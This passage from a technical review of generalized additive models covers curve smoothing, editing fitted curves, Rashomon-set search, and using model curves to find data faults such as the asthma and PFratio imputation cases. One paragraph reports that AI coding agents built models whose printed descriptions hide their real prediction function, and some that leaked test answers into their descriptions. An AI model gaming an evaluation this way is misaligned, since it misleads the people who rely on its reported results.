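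The strength of the penalty is hard to set, even for smooth relationships. Laub and colleagues tested their penalty on synthetic data with known true curves. The tuned model flattened some real turning points when the data had little noise, and left the curves too jagged when there was more.

### Letting software choose the type of curve

*Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to choose whether each variable gets no term, a straight line or a spline, and how smooth each spline should be. The algorithm recombines and alters a population of 80 models over 50 generations. It searches for models with low prediction error and low complexity, which Shankar and Cohen measure by the number of terms and the width of their confidence intervals.

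They ran it five times on a California housing dataset. The most accurate models had on average 3% less error than a standard spline GAM, and a complexity score of 0.28 instead of 0.44. Compromise models had 1% more error than the standard GAM but about a quarter of its complexity. One small dataset is weak evidence. The search also has no option for a step, so it could not have found the retirement-age model.

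In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent new types of model. They scored each type on its accuracy and on how well a language model could answer questions about a fitted model from its printed description alone. One of these types, SmartAdditive, prints a curve as a single coefficient if a straight line fits it well enough, and as a short table otherwise. The language model answered 69% of the questions about SmartAdditive correctly, compared with 49% for an EBM.

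Another of these models, HingeEBM, prints one slope per variable but predicts with a more complicated function. This defeats the purpose of a GAM, whose plots are supposed to show exactly how it predicts. A straight line is always monotone, so checking the printed slopes will reveal no violations, even if the curve used for prediction has a dip. Some of the agents' models also print the answers to test questions in their descriptions, which is cheating.

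*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) mixes the options instead of choosing one. Each variable gets a straight line plus linear and cubic splines at three levels of detail, and training determines how much of each to use. Every pair of variables gets a similar mixture. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, the model ranked 11th in regression and 7th in classification among about 30 methods.

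Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed a connected region from the middle of each of 22 datasets and tested the model on that region. Its accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of them. This may be because smooth curves continue through a gap in the data, but additivity could also be the reason, since the comparison did not include an additive model with steps. The model has no monotonicity constraint, and they set the weight of its roughness penalty to zero. Some of its curves bend sharply where there are no data. And because the model includes every pair of variables, a dataset with many variables produces too many heatmaps to read.

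### Editing curves by hand

Experts can also change a fitted curve directly. Hsiao and colleagues did this with their EBM, which they had trained on sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model predicted a lower risk for places where the groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater makes soil more likely to move. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the soil had moved at just two of them.

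They fitted monotone S-shaped curves to the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted, and drew the step for river distance by hand. They also replaced the parts of three heatmaps that disagreed most with the new curves. On the test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75, AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, and precision (the share of predicted movements that happened) from 0.82 to 0.72.

Hsiao and colleagues consider this acceptable for a model that agrees with physics. But the AUC fell by 9% in relative terms, about as much as in Koklev's test with deliberately reversed constraints. Although the two studies are very different, a loss of that size suggests the edits removed real information. They suspect that a missing variable, such as soil type, explains the odd patterns. If so, the original curves partly reflected soil type, and they will predict better wherever soils follow the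 same pattern. The edited model might do better in another city, but all the test sites were in Christchurch.

### Searching among the good models

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to make such changes without giving up much accuracy. They first run FastSparse with a weak sparsity penalty to choose the thresholds. Once these are fixed, a model is just a list of step heights, or a point in a space with one dimension per height. Near the best model, the loss rises roughly like a parabola in every direction, so the Rashomon set, with a margin of 1% in most of the experiments, is roughly an ellipsoid:

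(w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c) ≤ 1

Here w is the list of heights, c is the centre, and the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. The curvature of the loss gives a first version of Q. Gradient descent then makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping almost all of it inside the true set.

The ellipsoid is long in directions that the data constrain only weakly. If the loss may rise by 0.005 and has curvature h for one height, that height alone can change by about √(2 × 0.005/h) in either direction. For a bin with half the cases, h might be 0.1, which allows a change of about 0.3 in log-odds. For a bin with 0.5% of the cases, h would be about 0.001, which allows a change of about 3.

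To find a monotone model, a solver minimizes the left side of the inequality while requiring each height on the chosen curve to be at least as large as the previous one. This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. If the minimum is below 1, the ellipsoid contains a monotone model. The program can adjust all the curves, which keeps the loss low, whereas isotonic regression changes only one. However, the program can also shift a forbidden pattern onto a correlated variable, as constrained boosting can. For an edited curve, the solver finds the model in the ellipsoid closest to the requested one.

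Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this on a diabetes dataset. The curve for blood pressure mostly fell as pressure rose, but it jumped up at about 60. The solver found a version that only fell in 0.04 seconds. They then tried two specific edits, one that raised the curve to the left of the jump and one that put both sides at the same height. Both edits lay outside the set. The solver returned the closest models inside it within 0.003 seconds, and each still had a small jump at 60. (The falling curve followed the data, not medical expectation, since high blood pressure and diabetes often occur together.)

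Building the ellipsoid takes much longer, between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three other datasets. FastSparse can fit a new model in seconds, so building the ellipsoid is worthwhile mainly when an expert wants to try many changes. Merging neighbouring steps takes less than a millisecond, but the ellipsoid covers only the thresholds that FastSparse chose, so moving a jump to a new threshold means starting again.

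An edit outside the set may still be correct. The set contains the models that fit the available data well. If those data are misleading, as the data from the few Christchurch sites with shallow groundwater may be, all of these models can share the same fault.

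## Using the model to find faults and bias in data

An odd curve can be the first sign of a fault in the data. An analyst can look for such faults in five steps:

1. Fit a flexible model with little smoothing and no monotonicity constraints, and keep all the variables in it.
2. Look for sudden jumps, narrow dips and slopes in the wrong direction, and check how many cases lie behind each one.
3. Form a hypothesis about how the data arose. A clerk may have entered a default value, for example, or doctors may have followed a treatment rule.
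4. Check the hypothesis against the original records.
5. Repair the data or the model, refit, and see whether the pattern disappears.

The first step matters because some types of curve cannot show some faults. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the best four differed by only about 0.2 points, but their curves often disagreed. In tests on artificial outcomes generated from known curves, spline models were the most misleading, because they often predicted well but got the curves wrong. An analyst therefore can't use test accuracy to decide which plots to believe.

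### Risks that treatment hides

The best-known case comes from a study of pneumonia that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 11% died. The fitted model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective.

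The model had described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed care. More records from the same hospitals would not fix this, because they would contain the same treatment effect. The analyst has to remove or edit the asthma term, or find data on who received which treatment.

A less certain case involves blood pressure in MIMIC-II, a dataset of 24,508 intensive-care patients. The predicted risk of death rises with high systolic pressure, but in an EBM the risk dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, so a patient just above a threshold does better than one just below it. They inferred this from the curve and did not compare treatments.

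One of their experiments weakens this explanation. They replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a smooth spline model, which could not contain any effect of treatment thresholds. The tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so at least part of those two dips may come from the way trees fit the data. Treatment records could settle the question, because if the explanation is right, the share of patients on strong blood-pressure drugs should rise abruptly at 175, 200 and 225.

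### The dip at an oxygen ratio of 332

The PFratio measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood, and a low value is a bad sign. In MIMIC-II, the predicted risk of death drops sharply at a PFratio of about 332 and then goes back up. There is no medical reason for the risk to be so low at exactly that value.

Chang and colleagues trace the dip to missing values. Doctors usually don't measure the PFratio of healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the mean, 332, so many low-risk patients share that value. A spline cannot bend sharply enough to follow the dip, so it distorts the curve between 300 and 600 and underestimates the risk of patients in that range.

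*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 60% of the patients have no PFratio. Doctors often skip the measurement if colour returns quickly to a patient's fingertip after they pinch it. The dip hardly affects accuracy on this dataset, but it is dangerous for a patient whose measured PFratio is near the mean, because the model will rate that patient as low-risk. Editing the curve cannot fix this, since two groups with different risks are at the same point. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1.

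Zhong and colleagues examined the same dip by drawing 10,000 models from their approximate Rashomon set. They found a downward jump at that position in 7,012 of the models and an upward jump in some of the others. They suggested that the bin was unstable because it held only 0.012% of the cases, or about three patients.

The two teams may have used different versions of the data. Both list 24,508 patients and 17 variables, but Zhong and colleagues do not say how they handled missing values. Versions of the dataset seem to differ, because Chen and colleagues report a mean of 323.6 instead of 332. If Zhong and colleagues' version also had missing values replaced with the mean, about 60% of patients would share one value, too many for a bin of three. The unstable bin would then have to be another bin, perhaps a narrow one next to it.

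The two findings are therefore compatible. The rough calculation that allows the score of a half-full bin to move by 0.3 in log-odds allows the score of a three-patient bin to move by about 20, so it could easily jump either way. The score of a bin with 60% of the patients could hardly move, so a deep dip there would probably appear in almost every good model. Zhong and colleagues also accept the imputation explanation in their appendix. They cite a 2021 paper by Zhi Chen and others, *Using Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) to Detect Common Flaws in Data*, which attributes this jump and a similar one in bilirubin, a measure of liver function, to mean imputation.

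Anyone with the records could check this in a few minutes by counting the patients at exactly the mean value and refitting the model with missing values coded separately. If the dip disappears, imputation caused it.

### Other traces of missing values

Because mean imputation is common, Chen and colleagues automated the search for it. Filling gaps with the mean doesn't change the mean, so the imputed values always fall in the bin that contains the variable's mean. Their program measures how sharply the curve bends at every bin of every variable and marks roughly the most extreme 5% as outliers. If the bin with the mean is among them, the program flags the variable. It flagged four of the 13 continuous variables in MIMIC-II, including one with a spike too small for the researchers to notice by eye.

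More advanced imputation made the PFratio problem harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing value from similar patients or from the patient's other measurements. The missing values were probably near 1,000, a healthy level, but both methods filled in much lower ones. This lowered the predicted risk for seriously ill patients across PFratios from 0 to about 800, without leaving an obvious spike.

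A special code can also cause trouble if analysts treat it as a number. In a pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had a heart rate coded as zero because staff had not recorded normal rates. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The EBM's curve was flat across that gap at +0.22, higher than the score of −0.04 at zero. The model works as long as hospitals keep leaving out normal heart rates. If a hospital starts to record them, the model will give a healthy rate of 70 a higher risk score than it gave the same patients when their rate was coded as zero. Editing the model does fix this problem, and Chen and colleagues lowered the curve in the gap to match the score at zero.

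An analyst can also fit a GAM to predict whether a value is missing. In MIMIC-II, such models had an AUC above 0.84 for seven of the nine variables with missing values. Sodium was almost always present when bilirubin was, because the larger blood panel that includes bilirubin also includes sodium. Urea was more often missing for patients with a normal temperature, probably because doctors saw less reason to order the test. These patterns show how the hospital collected its data, which helps an analyst decide how to handle the missing values.

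### Giving missingness its own terms

*Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces M-GAM, which handles missing values without filling them in. M-GAM adds two kinds of yes-or-no column to the usual threshold indicators. A missingness indicator equals 1 when a given variable is missing. An adjustment column equals 1 when one variable is missing and another is below some threshold, so it changes the second variable's curve only for people whose value for the first is missing.

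As an invented example, the indicator might add −0.4 for a patient with no PFratio, and the blood pressure curve for such patients might rise by 0.2 at pressures below 90. The reader still sees one curve per variable, with a second version for when the PFratio is missing.

The number of columns grows quickly. With 23 variables, eight thresholds per variable and one reason for missingness, M-GAM has 184 threshold indicators, 23 missingness indicators and 4,048 adjustments. It therefore uses FastSparse to choose among them.

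McTavish and colleagues also proved that filling in missing values correctly can make predictions worse. Suppose the true values can predict the outcome with at most 80% accuracy, but whether a value is missing predicts it with 90% accuracy. Filling in every missing value correctly removes the information about which values were missing, so a model trained on the completed data can be at most 80% accurate.

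On real data, M-GAM was about as accurate as models built on imputed data, and at least ten times as fast to fit as methods that impute each dataset several times. On the FICO credit data, it needed only 20 nonzero weights to beat several denser alternatives. It was much more accurate than the alternatives when McTavish and colleagues deleted extra values, but they made the deletions depend on the outcome, which favours a model that uses missingness as a predictor.

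The same clue stops working if a hospital begins to measure everyone's PFratio. The indicator then no longer identifies healthy patients, and a model that relied on it will get worse. McTavish and colleagues acknowledge this risk. But the weight is visible, so someone who knows that the hospital has changed its practice can find the affected term.

### Bias and sparse models

A GAM's curve for race or sex may be an unreliable test for bias, because models that predict about equally well can disagree about the effect. Chang and colleagues compared three GAMs on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 defendants in Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. The models' AUCs were between 0.742 and 0.745. A spline model showed a strong effect of race and a fused-lasso model also showed an effect, but a greedy version of the EBM showed almost none.

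The greedy version always updates the variable that most reduces the error, so it uses fewer variables than the standard EBM and can predict from other variables that correlate with race. Chang and colleagues compared the two versions group by group, and also refitted the standard EBM without race. The table shows how much the loss rose relative to the standard EBM.

| Dataset and group | People | Greedy EBM | EBM without race |
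|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other | 343 | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
| Adult (income), everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| White | 27,816 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 3,124 | +5.4% | +1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | +5.6% | +0.7% |
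| Native American | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Other | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to small groups. The COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this. The loss for Asian defendants rose by 0.03 per person, or about 0.9 in total for the 31 defendants. Lowering a single prediction from 50% to 20% for someone who reoffends would add about the same amount. For the 11 Native American defendants, the greedy model was better.

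The 19% rise in the Adult data is harder to dismiss, since producing it would take about eight such predictions. But ignoring race can't be the main cause, because removing race from the standard EBM raised that group's loss by only 1%. The greedy model was about 5% worse even for the White majority, so it was a poorer model overall, and it did worst for the smallest group.

Several of the paper's authors, including Caruana, also helped develop EBMs, and the work for the paper began as an internship at Microsoft, which publishes InterpretML. They rank the EBM first overall, just ahead of an additive version of XGBoost, but they also report results that don't favour it. When they measured how well each method recovered known curves in its worst case, the fused lasso scored 54 out of 100 and the EBM 38.

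They did not test models with an L0 penalty, and FastSparse appeared only a year later. Such a model might treat small groups differently, because it doesn't shrink the terms it keeps. But it would probably not keep a term for 31 people. Reducing each person's loss by 0.03 lowers the average loss over all 6,172 defendants by about 0.00015. Zhong and colleagues typically used a penalty of 0.001 per step, which is more than six times as large. An analyst looking for bias should therefore start with a dense model, and report the loss for each group before and after making it sparse.

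### When two sets of curves fit equally well

Several models can disagree about race because of concurvity. This occurs when one variable's function can be imitated by a combination of the others' functions:

h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2) + h3(x3) + …

One can then add any multiple of h1 to the first curve and subtract the same multiple of each other function from its own curve. The predictions hardly change, but the plots can look completely different. Centring the curves doesn't prevent this.

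Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with seven artificial variables. The outcome is

Y = 2·X1² + X5³ + 2·sin(X6) + noise

and X5 is X3² plus a little noise of its own. The term X5³ is therefore close to X3⁶, so a curve for X3 can replace the one for X5. A NAM with X1, X5 and X6 had a root-mean-square error of 0.528, and one with X1, X3 and X6 had 0.539. The difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Only X5 affects the outcome directly, but an analyst who didn't know the formula could easily choose X3.

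The data may be biased even if the curve for race is flat, because prior arrests or another variable may carry the same information. A steep curve also doesn't prove that race itself causes the outcome.

Some training methods penalize correlation between the curves to make them more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried one on two variables with a correlation of 0.9. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so a reader still couldn't separate the two effects.

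Looking at many good models is more informative than looking at one. Zhong and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest importance a variable has across their approximate Rashomon set, where importance is the average absolute height of the variable's curve. In their diabetes data, glucose mattered a lot even in the model that relied on it least. The same calculation for race would show whether an accurate model can do without it, but not whether other variables have taken its place.

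### What confidence intervals can settle

Chen and colleagues used a standard significance test to judge whether values are missing purely by chance. If they are, the score for "missing" should be zero. They tried the test on 200 artificial datasets whose values were missing purely by chance. At the 5% level, it should have given a false alarm about 5% of the time. The actual rate was 8% with a tenth of the values missing, and 0.5% with a fifth or more missing, so the error bars used in the test were evidently unreliable.

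Fang and colleagues derived confidence intervals for EBM curves, which can help an analyst decide whether a dip is larger than chance would produce. A dip that depends on three patients should have a very wide interval, though the large-sample theory behind the intervals may not hold for so few people. An analyst who scans 400 bins should expect about 20 of the 95% intervals to miss the true value by chance.

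The intervals don't show why a curve dips. If 60% of patients share a filled-in PFratio, the interval at that value will be narrow, and the dip will be statistically certain even though it has no medical meaning. The asthma effect would also be statistically certain. Concurvity is another problem, because a different set of curves may predict equally well even when the interval around the curve from one fitting method is narrow.

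### Language models as readers

A model with 50 variables takes a long time to inspect. A language model could help by comparing each curve with general medical knowledge, flagging the odd ones and suggesting which records to check. However, the language model that Singh and colleagues tested got about half of its questions about a printed EBM wrong, and those questions tested only whether it could read a model, which is the first part of finding a fault.

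The asthma case would make a poor test because it is so widely known that a language model may remember it. A better test would be to plant faults in a clean dataset, for example by replacing some values with the mean, and count both the faults the language model finds and its false alarms. The test should also include real but surprising effects, because a language model that flags everything unusual would lead analysts to alter correct data.
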